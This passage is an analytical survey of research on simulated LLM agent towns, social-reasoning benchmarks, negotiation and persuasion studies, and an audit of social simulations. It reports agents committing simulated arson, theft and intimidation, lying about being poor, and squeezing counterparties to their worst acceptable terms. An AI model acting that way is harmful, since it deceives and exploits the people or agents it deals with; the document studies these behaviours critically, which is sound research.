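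Checking the flags removes false alarms but can't find lies that the judge missed. The judge was given at most 300 characters of detail about each action. When a batch of fifty actions failed, the program recorded them all as innocent, which affected up to 200 actions in each of the Claude and Grok towns. The judge was also from the same model family as the agents in the Gemini town, so it may have been lenient there.

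### Better behaved in company?

The three Grok agents in the mixed town broke the rules in 0.4% of their actions, compared with 4.6% in the town where every agent ran on Grok. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to the influence of law-abiding neighbours. The rate for Claude's agents rose from zero to 0.04%. The researchers call such changes "normative drift" and conclude that an agent's safety depends partly on the other agents around it.

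The figure for Grok is based on ten offences in 2,277 actions. Blackbox committed nine of them, Anvil one and Genome none. Blackbox's own rate was 1.4%, while the combined rate for Anvil and Genome was about a seventh of Grok's overall rate.

Grok also played different characters in the two towns. In its own town it played all ten, including Flora and Anchor, whose role calls for confrontation, and both were fighting on the first day. In the mixed town Gemini played those two. Separating the effect of living with other models from the effect of playing different characters would require comparing Blackbox, Anvil and Genome in both towns, and the paper doesn't include those figures.

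An agent's role, or chance, seems to matter a great deal. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town ran on the same model and had the same neighbours, but Flora broke the rules in 7.8% of her actions, Mira in 3.1% and Anchor in 0.6%. Flora and Mira together committed 216 of the town's 237 offences. Akkil and colleagues argue that the model matters more than the role, citing Kade's rate of 3.6% in the Grok town and 0.07% on Claude in the mixed one. But Kade's neighbours also differed between the two towns, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the model.

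Emergence World describes the majority in the mixed town inconsistently. It calls the majority low-violation when explaining why Grok's agents improved there, but high-violation when explaining what is impressive about Claude's agents, who continued to write research papers there. Eight of the ten agents committed only 21 offences between them, so "low" is the better description by head count, even though Flora and Mira made the town dangerous.

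The company's post refers to "Claude-based agents" that adopted intimidation and theft, and Verdict, a business and technology site, repeats the plural. In the log, one of the two Claude agents, Kade, committed three offences, all on one day, and the other, Lovely, committed none. Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each. Kade threatened her once and stole from her twice, and broke no other rule in 4,122 actions.

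Kade's clean record in the Claude town covers only 1,826 actions. If each action had the same chance of being an offence in both towns, 3 in 4,122, the expected number of offences in the Claude town would be 1.3, and the chance of none would be about 26%. So a clean record there would not be surprising even if Kade's tendencies were the same in both towns.

Another possible explanation, besides drift and chance, is that nobody in the Claude town ever burned down Kade's home. An agent that retaliates against an arsonist has not necessarily picked up the arsonist's habits. In Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), Akkil says that both hugs and crimes cascade, so that an agent who has been hugged tends to hug others within the next hour. The paper contains no measurement of this. Researchers could use the log to compare how often agents commit crimes against uninvolved neighbours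 in the hour after being attacked with how often they do so at other times. Kade's thefts from Flora would not count, because she was involved.

### Mira's last vote

*Emergence coverage*, Emergence AI's list of press reports, includes a Guardian headline about an "AI Bonnie and Clyde". The headline refers to Mira and Flora, two agents who had declared themselves romantic partners and set fire to much of their town. In the company's post, Akkil and colleagues report that Mira later cast the deciding vote for her own removal and wrote in her diary that this was "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

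The vote, the diary entry, the fires and the relationship label are the kinds of events the program logs. Mira's motive is not, and accounts of it differ. The security company Malwarebytes wrote that she voted "when the guilt set in". Shaastra wrote that she was facing the consequences of her actions. The company's post mentions a breakdown in governance and in the relationship. Verdict reported that she also voted to remove her partner, which complicates any explanation based on remorse. In the diary line, Mira mentions coherence but not guilt.

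The reports even disagree about which town this happened in. Malwarebytes includes the story in the results for Gemini, while Verdict places it in the mixed town. The towns are easy to confuse, because every town had a Mira and a Flora, and in the mixed town both ran on Gemini. The vote isn't in the paper.

Mira's diary is weak evidence of a motive, because it is also text that the model wrote to continue her story. The prompt encouraged grand statements by giving every agent a "soul" (a list of core beliefs that override everything else) and telling it to find fulfilment. A model with that prompt and a history of arson and failed romance might well write a tragic ending, because stories like this often have one.

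If the researchers could restart the town from shortly before the vote, they could test whether guilt over the fires explains why Mira voted to remove herself. They would run the final days many times, with and without her memories of the fires. If she voted for her own removal equally often in both cases, guilt could not be the reason.

Reports of the experiment also gave causes that the study never tested. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026) says the researchers think the models committed crimes because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. But Grok's agents were punching each other within hours, and Akkil and colleagues write in their post that they make no causal claims about the models. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards lists the story in an AI-generated entry, *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion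 in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), although the arson happened only in the simulation.

### Ten agents, one sample

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the general outcome was the same each time, though the numbers varied. They don't give the number of runs, and they publish figures from only one run per town. They chose cheap, fast versions of the models because running ten agents with 120 tools for fifteen days on each company's best model would have been expensive. They warn that their results are not a ranking of models. Emergence AI says a second round of Emergence World made the news in September 2026, so these results may already be out of date.

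With a single run, a researcher might treat the ten agents, or their thousands of actions, as the sample. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, November 2026) tested whether that is legitimate. The experiment used eight identical copies of the model Qwen3-122B. Half received one private briefing about how to divide a public budget, and the other half received a different one. In some runs the copies then talked in pairs for thirty rounds, each within its own half, and in others they did not talk. Before and after, every copy answered the same ten-question personality test, which had nothing to do with budgets.

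Copies that had talked changed their answers more. The extra change was small, adding up to 0.92 points over the five personality traits, or about 0.18 points per trait. But all eight runs with conversation showed more change than any of the five runs without it. Thirteen runs can be divided into groups of eight and five in 1,287 ways, so a difference this large would come up by chance about once in 1,287 tries. In a second scenario, with a different budget, the extra change was 0.91 points.

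Conversation may not be the main cause of the changed answers. When each copy instead wrote privately for the same number of steps, its answers changed about three-quarters as much, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. But after thirty rounds the copies were no longer interchangeable, and those that had talked to each other also shared a history. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a group of agents that has interacted should count as one observation, however many agents it contains.

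Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, which arises when they interview many people from the same village:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of observations and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ were only 0.01, the 2,277 actions of the Grok agents in the mixed town would carry as much information as about 96 independent ones. If it were 0.1, they would carry as much as about ten. The true value is unknown and can't be estimated from one run, because measuring how much of the similarity comes from a shared history requires several towns with different histories. The comparison between 4.6% and 0.4% therefore compares one town with one other town.

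Repeated runs solve this problem, and the 85 runs in *Artificial Leviathan* show that they are practical when the simulation is small. The unpublished runs of Emergence World might already be enough to show whether Grok's agents are reliably calmer when they share a town with agents running on other models.

### Four models and no people

Some differences between the towns are large enough to need little statistical analysis. The towns had the same prompts, tools, roles and rules, yet one model's agents spent the first day passing laws while another's spent it in fist fights. Akkil's team saw the same general outcomes in its other runs, so the models themselves almost certainly account for much of the difference. These results could help someone choose a model to run a group of agents for weeks, at least among these versions and with these prompts.

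The towns provide no such evidence about people, because there is no human group to compare the agents with. No one has run the simulation with ten human players under the same rules, which include three credits each, a tool for arson and death at zero energy. The crimes are also unlike real ones, since a building burns for four hours and the prompt presents violence both as a crime and as a way to meet a need.

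The variety of outcomes is a reason to doubt that simulated towns reveal how people behave when resources are scarce and they make their own laws. If the towns did, changing the model should not matter much. But someone who saw only Claude's town might conclude that such people become legislators, and someone who saw only Grok's that they rob each other and die.

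## Private information: do agents reason about each other?

A man is selling an antique chair for $100. He would take as little as $70, but he tells nobody. A woman looking at the chair would pay up to $85, and she keeps that to herself. Any price from $70 to $85 would suit them both.

A novelist writing this scene knows both figures. She can have the woman offer $75, the man sigh about his grandmother, and the two of them settle on $78. The conversation sounds natural, although neither character has had to find anything out.

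Two real people would have to negotiate without knowing each other's limits. If the woman opens at $85, she gives up everything she might have saved. If she opens at $30, he may take offence. Each has to guess the other's limit, she from how fast he comes down from $100 and he from how long she stays, and either may be bluffing. If her limit had been $65, the sensible outcome would have been no sale, and they would have had to discover that too.

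Someone who reads only the finished conversation may not be able to tell which of these processes produced it. The same problem arises in a simulated town, where one language model usually plays everybody. The ledger in Emergence World could show that an agent's claim to be poor was false, but not whether the agent had considered what its neighbours knew. To test that, researchers have to control what each agent knows.

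### Seven scores for one conversation

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built *SOTOPIA*, a test bed for this, at Carnegie Mellon University. Two characters meet in a situation both know about, and each has a private goal. In the paper's version of the sale of the chair on the patio, the buyer wants to get the chair for $80 and the seller wants to sell it for $90. Forty characters with jobs, personalities and secrets, combined with 90 scenarios, give 450 tasks. How much characters see of each other's profiles depends on their relationship. Friends see everything except secrets, and strangers see nothing. The characters take up to twenty turns, in which they can speak, gesture, act, do nothing or leave.

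A judge then scores each character on seven dimensions. Goal completion, believability and new knowledge run from 0 to 10. Keeping secrets and obeying social rules run from −10 to 0, so a character can only lose points on them. Effects on the relationship and the character's finances run from −5 to 5. Because believability and goal completion are scored separately, a character can score 10 on the first and 0 on the second.

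GPT-4 did most of the judging. People also scored 200 conversations, and for characters played by models, GPT-4's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.71 on goals but only 0.45 on believability.

Zhou and colleagues also chose the twenty tasks that were hardest for GPT-4 and had people play the characters. GPT-4 averaged 4.85 on goals against human partners, while people averaged 5.95 against GPT-4 and 6.15 against each other. GPT-4 scored 9.25 on believability, and people scored 9.10 to 9.15. Given how the tasks were chosen, the goal scores show GPT-4 near its worst, but a test of believability alone would have missed the gap between GPT-4 and people.

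The transcripts suggest why GPT-4 lost points. As a buyer with a secret target of $454, it sometimes opened the bidding at $454, so haggling could only take the price above its target. A person with the same target opened at $400. GPT-4 also tended to repeat what the other character had said before giving its own answer, and it used 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for humans.

### One author or two

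Some of the same researchers compared three ways of generating SOTOPIA's conversations in *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024). In the first, a single model saw both profiles and both goals and wrote the whole conversation as a script. In the second, two separate agents took turns, and each saw only its own side. The third was a control in which two agents also took turns, but each could read the other's goal and secrets. The researchers called these agents mind readers.

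They ran 450 conversations for each method on each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, with GPT-4 as judge.

| Who wrote the conversation | Goals, GPT-3.5 | Believability, GPT-3.5 | Goals, Mixtral | Believability, Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One author who knows everything | 8.44 | 9.35 | 8.40 | 9.35 |
| Two mind readers | 7.45 | 9.30 | 8.30 | 9.22 |
| Two agents with private information | 6.95 | 9.35 | 7.49 | 9.26 |
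| Two agents trained on scripts | 7.93 | 9.44 | – | – |

With both models, characters met their goals best when a single author wrote both sides of the conversation, and worst when separate agents kept their information private. Mind readers, the separate agents that could see each other's secrets, closed about nine-tenths of this gap with Mixtral, so missing information was most of the problem there, but only about a third with GPT-3.5. The rest of the advantage came from having one author, which can make both characters want the conversation to end well.

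GPT-4 gave the scripts and the exchanges between separate agents nearly the same believability scores. But nine graduate students who compared pairs of conversations found the scripts much more natural than the agents' exchanges, which were wordy and repetitive.

The single model that wrote both characters' lines succeeded through different shortcuts in different scenarios. In one, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. Donovan and Benjamin each have a list of five friends that includes Jacob. In the script, Donovan mentions Jacob almost at once. On average, the shared friend's name came up 13% of the way through a script and 39% of the way through a conversation between separate agents, who had to compare hobbies and employers first.

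In the sales, 94% of scripts ended in a deal, compared with 30% of conversations between separate agents, who often walked away when agreement looked unlikely. Here the mind readers also did significantly worse than the scripts, even though they knew the other side's target. A high rate of deals isn't necessarily a sign of skill. If a buyer wants to pay $80 and a seller wants $90, one of them has to give way, and real people sometimes don't. Without a human deal rate for the same sales, we can't tell whether 30% was too low.

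Zhou and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 write 1,252 new scripts and used them to train the separate agents further, one line at a time, showing only the speaker's own information. The trained agents spoke more briefly, at about fifteen words a turn, and the students no longer clearly preferred the scripts. The overall score for goals rose from 6.95 to 7.93, closing about two-thirds of the gap.

Most of that rise came from the sales, where the share of deals jumped from 30% to 93%. The researchers think the model had learned to be agreeable rather than to bargain. It barely improved at finding a shared friend. In one example, Donovan, played by the trained model, asks Benjamin whether he knows Chris, then whether he knows Demetrius, but neither is on Benjamin's list. The scripts had taught the model to mention a name early, but an author who knew who the shared friend was had chosen the names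 in those scripts.

This matters for simulated towns because it is easy to overlook how a dialogue was generated. Zhou and colleagues had to read Smallville's code to learn which method it used, and found that an early version generated both sides of a dialogue with a single request. They recommend that anyone who publishes a simulation state what each agent could see.

### What Mary doesn't know

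Psychologists test children's theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think, with a story about two girls. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket when she comes back understands that Sally can believe something false. This story appears many times in language models' training data, so a correct answer from a model is weak evidence of theory of mind.

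For *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) had language models write 3,600 less familiar stories and kept the 1,147 that all three human checkers approved. In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, but the crisps inside are mouldy. Each story has three questions, in this case whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

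| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

All five models correctly answered that Mary was unaware of the mould, but they did worse when they had to use that fact. GPT-4o's score of 15.3% is far below chance, which means it repeatedly made the same mistake of judging Mary as if she knew what the reader knows. Reasoning step by step did not reliably help. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour, "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, would keep a safe distance.

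The question about whether Mary was reasonable is the least clear of the three. Somebody could answer no because buying mouldy crisps is a bad idea, without meaning to blame Mary, so some of the low scores may reflect a different reading of "reasonable". This ambiguity doesn't explain the low scores on the question about what she will do next.

In a sandbox town, an agent would make the same error when predicting what a neighbour will do. The prompt for Isabella's lines contains what she knows. If she has moved her party to another day without telling Klaus, a model that reasons as GPT-4o did about the snake would expect him to turn up on the new day.

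Reminding a model of its own answer to the first question often helped a lot. With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for predicting behaviour rose from 67.0% to 96.9%, and its score for judging behaviour from 24.9% to 84.1%. GPT-4o's score for judging rose only to 42.2%.

A model that improves with a reminder may lack an ability or may have one that it fails to use. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested three small open models with reminders, solved examples and brief extra training on each problem. On the SimpleToM stories, Llama-3.1-8B recognised what characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised the accuracy of its behaviour predictions to 63.2%, and a reminder with extra training raised it to 69.7%.

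That suggests the model had some of the ability but did not use it. But solved examples raised the same model's prediction score to 66.0% while cutting its score for judging behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%. An agent that had learned to reason from Mary's point of view should have improved at both. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the usual way of testing understates what these models can do, but they leave open whether the models also lack something. Scores also depend on the method. The same Llama model judged behaviour correctly 54.6% of the time in Gu and colleagues' test.

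### Knowing, asking and bargaining

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the knowing-doing gap. Conversations test the doing better than stories do, because an agent has to act on what it has inferred. Several groups ran conversation tests in 2026.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each side had private priorities. In some runs, the researchers gave one side a ranked summary of the other's priorities, which should have helped it concede on less important terms and hold out on more important ones. When only the seller had the summary, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had one.

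The model, Qwen3-235B, understood the summary, and its written reasoning named the buyer's priorities early and correctly. It then offered the buyer those things without getting enough in return. The final terms followed the first price anyone mentioned more closely than they followed either side's priorities. Deals were no more efficient when the agents had to state what they would give and ask for before each offer.

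The newest models do use such information, and sometimes they use it ruthlessly. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in games where each agent had to maximise its own gain. One game is very close to the sale of the chair. A seller has a secret cost, c, a buyer has a secret value, v, and they bargain over a price, p. The researchers scored each deal for balance:

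balance = 4 × (v − p) × (p − c) / (v − c)²

If the seller's cost is $70 and the buyer's value is $85, a price of $77.50 scores 1 because each side gains $7.50. A price of $84 scores 0.25, and no deal scores 0. The agents learned either nothing about the other side, only whether a price existed that would suit both, or the exact cost and value.

When the agents could exchange only two messages, one made an offer and the other accepted or refused it. GPT-5.1 sellers who made the offer took 69% of the gain when they knew only that a deal was possible, and 97% when they knew the buyer's exact value. When the buyer made the offer, the seller's share fell from 27% to 0.4%. The agents worked out the worst terms the other side would still accept and offered those. In a narrow sense, they were acting on what somebody else wants. People usually behave differently, since many refuse an insulting offer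 even when they would gain by accepting it, so a simulation can become less realistic as its agents become more strategic.

Longer talks lessened this for most models. Deals between informed GPT-6 Sol agents scored 0.83 for balance with six messages, up from 0.06 with two. Knowing the exact figures, rather than only that a deal was possible, improved the overall result for seven of the ten models. It worsened the result for GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7, with Grok 4.7's score falling from 0.71 to 0.17.

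More information could also reduce the agents' combined gain. In another game, two agents swapped goods that they valued differently. When GPT-6 Sol agents knew each other's exact values, rather than only which good the other preferred, their combined gain fell from 98% to 91% of the maximum. In the markets that gave the second agent more room to profit, its share rose by 11 percentage points and the first agent's fell by 22.5. Cosentino's sellers had similar knowledge and gave it away. Newer models may not fully explain the different results, because the games differ and both agents had the figures in this one. But it's no longer safe to say that models can't use knowledge of another agent to their advantage.

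In these runs the researchers supplied the secrets, but the ability to find them out is more relevant to a town. Erdogan and colleagues have some evidence on that, from only six markets. Agents who started with no information about each other usually gained more from longer conversations than agents who started with full information. For GPT-5.1, going from two messages to twelve added 31 percentage points without information and 3 with full information. Talking partly made up for the missing information, but an agent can get it by asking a cooperative partner, without inferring anything.

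Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, report similar competence. In 9,840 negotiations in which only the buyer knew how much demand to expect, nine models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gain before accounting for delay. They took 2.98 rounds on average, while perfectly rational players would have taken 1.25. If delay makes a deal less valuable, this delay wastes between 21% and 34% of the possible gain.

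The clearest remaining weakness is that agents don't ask each other for information. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS Wang and colleagues, 2026), the successor to SOTOPIA, put three to five agents in a workplace conversation with public and private channels. Each agent had facts to share, facts to keep secret and facts to obtain. In one scenario, a manager, a human-resources officer and a finance officer plan redundancies, and the human-resources officer must not reveal that one employee is on protected leave. A model judge scored how well the agents shared and asked, how quickly they learned what they needed, and how often they leaked secrets, and the researchers combined these into one score between 0 and 1. The best of six models, GPT-5 with extra prompting, scored 0.62.

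Every model did worst at asking colleagues for information. In 79.8% of the failures, the agent never asked, although it had a list of which colleagues were likely to know about each subject. Most of the useful exchange happened by the fourth round, although conversations averaged about eighteen rounds. The much smaller models in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) showed a similar pattern when bargaining. Active listening and sympathetic questions made up under 5% of their strategies, compared with 30% of people's.

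YS and colleagues also tested whether thinking about others is what helps. When GPT-4o agents kept a running record of what each colleague knew and wanted, their score rose from 0.15 to 0.40. To check whether any orderly notes would help as much, the researchers had control agents keep a record of the same size and structure, updated just as often, but about their own plans. These agents scored 0.33, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from keeping notes and the rest from keeping notes about other people. Agents with records of their colleagues shared more of the right facts and leaked fewer secrets, while agents with records of themselves were better at asking.

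Results on the original SOTOPIA need increasing caution because developers now train on it. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), one model learns by playing both sides of SOTOPIA's conversations, and GPT-5-Chat scores the result. The model may become better at dealing with people, or only at getting high scores from GPT-5-Chat when it talks to a copy of itself. Higher scores may not show which, since the agents that learned in 2024 to close 93% of their sales also improved their scores.

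Agents in a town also interact repeatedly over time. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) put characters through a long series of linked episodes. On the harder scenarios, the agents stayed consistent but got worse at reaching their goals, while people kept doing well. An agent can remember what a neighbour said last week and still fail to work out what to do about it.

### Better than champion debaters

Language models can still be good at dealing with people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The experts chose their own issues, prepared in advance, practised for hours and could win bonuses of £1,000.

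When an agent in a simulated town rambles, forgets to ask a question or agrees to a Shakespeare reading at her own party, that doesn't necessarily mean language models can't do better. The town may run on an old or cheap model, its program may leave the useful memory out of the prompt, or the model may be playing a pleasant neighbour, as the persona suggests.

But persuading people isn't the same as reasoning about what they think. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the amount of information it can supply quickly. After coaching, the experts tied with an AI that was limited to human reply speed and message length. Earlier experiments reviewed in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also found that most of the persuasive effect came from factual detail, and that tailoring the argument to the listener had only a small effect, though one study found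 that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile worked better. A model can therefore win an argument with a stranger by knowing a lot about the subject and very little about the person, a skill that neighbours in a town rarely need.

The same kind of agent may look social or antisocial depending on its set-up. Moltbook is a discussion forum on which every member is an AI agent. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from its first weeks in early 2026. Of the agents who posted, 91.4% never came back to their own threads. Only 3.3% of interactions went both ways, compared with 22 to 60% on human platforms, and 64.6% of comments had no argumentative connection with the post they answered. These agents had no lasting memory and no goals of their own. Every half hour, a program fetched a list of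 instructions from the site and the agent followed it. When the operators changed a hard limit or a step in the list, behaviour changed at once, while general advice, such as to upvote good posts, had little effect. The forum shows what agents do when their set-up gives them no reason to care who replied, but it provides little evidence about whether they could work out what another member was thinking if they had such a reason.

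### Acting as if

Even if an agent bargains well, keeps its secrets and asks the right neighbour the right question, someone may object that it only behaves as if it were reasoning about others. A defender can reply that behaving this way counts as reasoning.

There is a good case that agents can reason about each other. We can't look inside other people's heads, so we judge whether a colleague understands us by whether she adjusts to what we know and want, including in situations new to us both. If an agent did the same in every situation anyone could devise, the claim that it still wasn't reasoning would make no observable difference. Models work by predicting the next word, but that doesn't settle the matter, because predicting the next word of a negotiation well may require keeping track of what each side knows.

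The critic's best reply is that different processes can produce the same behaviour in one task and different behaviour in another. A novelist can make a buyer stop at exactly the right price, as if she had guessed the seller's limit. The agents trained on scripts closed deals like keen negotiators, and the difference showed only when the task changed to finding a shared friend. Some critics go further. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the one it needs. It would pass any test of that length, but most people feel that it understands nothing.

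Experiments can't settle the argument about Block's machine, because he designed it to pass them. No real model could work as his machine does, by storing replies for every possible conversation, because there are far too many. A real model has to generalise, and experiments can show whether it does so from what others know or from what people usually say.

The most direct method is to change only what one character knows about another. With the man selling the chair, a researcher could run the sale a hundred times with the same prompt, then another hundred with one added sentence telling him that the buyer has overheard his lowest price of $70. A seller who considers what the buyer knows should stop insisting that he couldn't possibly go below $90. One who is reproducing the usual patio-sale talk will carry on. In a third set, the seller knows that the buyer has misheard the price as $80,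 so he should hold out for $80. A model is less likely to pass this version by accident, because one that merely reacts to the words "overheard" and "$70" would go below $80.

Two further checks would strengthen the result. The researchers could set the sale in an invented market with unfamiliar goods and rules, so that the model can't rely on examples of haggling in its training text. They could also make changes that should not matter, such as reversing the order of two facts in the prompt. If those changes affect the price as much as the buyer's knowledge does, the seller's good behaviour in the original sale was probably luck.

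A defender should accept these tests because they measure behaviour. A critic should accept that an agent that passes all of them is doing what *social reasoning* means in this field, whatever else it may lack. Their remaining disagreement would be about consciousness or understanding, and claims about how agents in a town treat each other don't depend on either.

Neither Smallville's interviews nor Emergence World's audit varied what one character knew about another, but a simulated town is well suited to doing so. In Emergence World, the researchers could hide agents' credit balances from their neighbours in half the runs. If agents consider what their neighbours know when they lie, they should falsely claim to be poor more often in those runs.

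Researchers could test whether agents reason about what others know by having Isabella, in Smallville, move the Valentine's Day party to the following evening and tell Maria, who wants Klaus to come. In half the runs, Klaus would also hear the news in Maria's presence, and in the other half he would not, and Maria would know that. The researchers would read the log to see whether she goes to find him. They would not ask her where he will be, because the model may have learned to answer that kind of question from the Sally-Anne false-belief test. If she tells him equally often in both halves, she is passing on news to whomever she meets. If she seeks him out mainly when he hasn't heard, she is taking into account that he doesn't know about the change.

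## An audit of 576 social simulations

Few designers of simulated societies take such precautions. Their prompts often tell agents how to behave, or describe a famous experiment so closely that a language model can guess its purpose. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits 576 simulations for these and other flaws, drawing on 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. The version of 11 September 2026 reports that 91.1% of the simulations failed at least one of six tests and that 14 passed all six.

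The auditors searched four databases and found 2,575 papers, which three language models sorted by majority vote. To check the sorting, two people sorted a sample of 100 papers, and their results matched the models' on 97. Language models then extracted the details of each simulation, and fixed rules turned these into passes and fails.

### Six ways to fail

PIMMUR stands for the six tests: profile, interaction, memory, minimal control, unawareness and realism.

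*Profile* means that the agents differ from one another in at least one of these: facts such as age or occupation, way of thinking, values, life story, personality or role. De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023) simulated a growing network of friends in which each agent was only a name and a number of existing friends, so a newcomer could not choose friends by personality.

*Interaction* means that one agent's actions reach another. Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) studied herd behaviour by giving an agent a question and a list of answers that others had supposedly chosen. The researchers had prepared the list, so the agent had no other agents to interact with.

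*Memory* means that agents act more than once and keep something from one round to the next. In a telephone game by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), each of fifteen agents rewords a message once and passes it on. A person repeating gossip would also forget parts of it and add an opinion.

*Minimal control* means that the prompt doesn't push agents towards the expected result. The auditors count a sentence in the prompt as steering if the simulation would still run without it but would probably not produce the same finding. For example, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied how belief in fake news spreads, and their prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing opinions.

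A persona can also count as steering, depending on the research question. Making most agents selfish is fair in a study of how selfish people share money, but not in a study of how people in general share it. Similarly, Maria's crush on Klaus is a fair part of her persona unless someone claims that romance arose in Smallville by itself.

*Unawareness* means that the model can't infer what the researchers are studying. Cisneros-Velarde (2024) gave agents a list of who liked and disliked whom and asked for their new opinions. Every model the auditors tested recognised a well-known theory of friendship in the prompt.

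*Realism* means that the researchers compared the outcome with data from real people. Cisneros-Velarde's study fails this criterion too, because he compared his agents with the theory and not with records of actual friendships.

### Three out of eight

| Test | All simulations that passed | Open-ended societies that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | 85.4% | 100% |
| Interaction | 92.6% | 100% |
| Memory | 83.5% | 100% |
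| Minimal control | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Unawareness | 37.7% | 87.5% |
| Realism | 36.1% | 0% |

Six language models judged every prompt for minimal control and unawareness, and a simulation failed if at least three of them found a problem. On average, the models found steering in 50.6% of prompts and guessed the purpose of the simulation 65.2% of the time.

The open-ended societies are ten simulations that researchers ran to see what would happen, without a particular phenomenon in mind. They include Smallville, the agent forum Moltbook, and sandboxes set in a school, a workplace and a family.

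All ten passed on profile, interaction and memory, but these tests are easy to pass. An agent passes the profile test if it has a role, and the memory test if its prompt keeps old messages. John Lin would pass despite his false news about Jennifer's candidacy.

None of the simulated societies were compared with human data. But 69% of the simulations of how news and rumours spread were, probably because social media provide records to compare them with.

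The high score for unawareness is partly automatic, because the models had to name the phenomenon under study and an open-ended town has no single phenomenon to name. The towns still have an advantage over laboratory games, since the models recognised every bargaining game they could judge.

A score of 37.5% is impossible for ten simulations, because it would mean that 3.75 of them passed. It is three out of eight. Some researchers publish only part of their prompts or link to an empty code repository, and the auditors leave such cases out of the calculation:

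pass rate = passes / (passes + fails)

The auditors regard their pass rates as upper limits, because researchers who don't report something probably didn't do it. That is a reasonable guess, but the true rates could be higher. If the two missing societies had both steered their agents, the rate would be 30%, and if neither had, it would be 50%. With only eight cases, a different verdict on one town would move the rate by 12.5 percentage points.

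Gaps in the records also explain why the 91.1% of simulations that failed at least one test and the 14 (2.4%) that passed them all don't add up to 100%. The remaining 37 or so failed none of the tests the auditors could check, but lacked information on at least one.

### Guessing the experiment

People who guess what a psychologist hopes to find may act accordingly. In a 1959 study of hypnosis, Martin Orne found the expected effect only in participants who could state his hypothesis. A language model's training data probably includes descriptions of the most famous experiments, which would make their hypotheses easier for the model to guess.

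In a pilot review of 39 papers, the auditors had used older models, such as GPT-4o, which guessed the purpose 50.8% of the time. They take the rise to 65.2% with newer models as a sign that the problem grows as models improve. This may be right, but the two figures come from different sets of simulations. The newer models may also have been trained on some of the audited papers, in which case they might recognise the prompts however well the researchers disguised them.

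The models that did the guessing were all released in 2026 and were mostly not the ones that had played the agents. A simulation run on gpt-3.5-turbo in 2023 can therefore fail because GPT-5.6 recognises it now, even if gpt-3.5-turbo did not.

Recognising an experiment when asked is also different from acting on that knowledge. Bin Tareaf separately asked the twelve models in his benchmark whether they recognised its games, and their answers did not predict how they played.

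### Fake news without the hint

The auditors reran five published simulations with the flaws fixed. The fake-news study is the cleanest comparison because they changed only one instruction.

The simulation runs for twenty rounds with thirty agents of different ages and personalities, two of whom start with a false story. In each round, every agent talks with three others, thinks over what it has heard, and decides whether to believe the story. The researchers borrow the term "infected" from epidemiology for an agent that currently believes it. The auditors ran each of six stories three times on gpt-3.5-turbo.

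With the original prompt, 56.1% of agents were infected at the end, compared with 32.8% without the sentence about confirmation bias. When the auditors reworded the prompts without changing their meaning, a gap of 16 points remained, so the difference doesn't depend on the exact wording. The published test statistics mix two ways of comparing the runs, but the drop from 56.1% to 32.8% is significant under either. The results varied a lot from run to run, and eighteen runs on six stories are weaker evidence than runs on eighteen different stories would be.

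The agents' written reasoning suggests how the sentence affected them. Agents that had it in their prompts repeated it and then endorsed the story. Agents without it often asked for independent verification or used the model's general knowledge. They were especially sceptical of scientific falsehoods, such as one about hurricanes at the equator, and nearly all groups rejected these within five rounds.

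But the instruction told agents to distrust whatever contradicted their existing opinions, and only two of the thirty began with the story. Taken literally, it should have made most of them harder to convince. It may have worked mainly as a hint that the researchers expected the story to spread.

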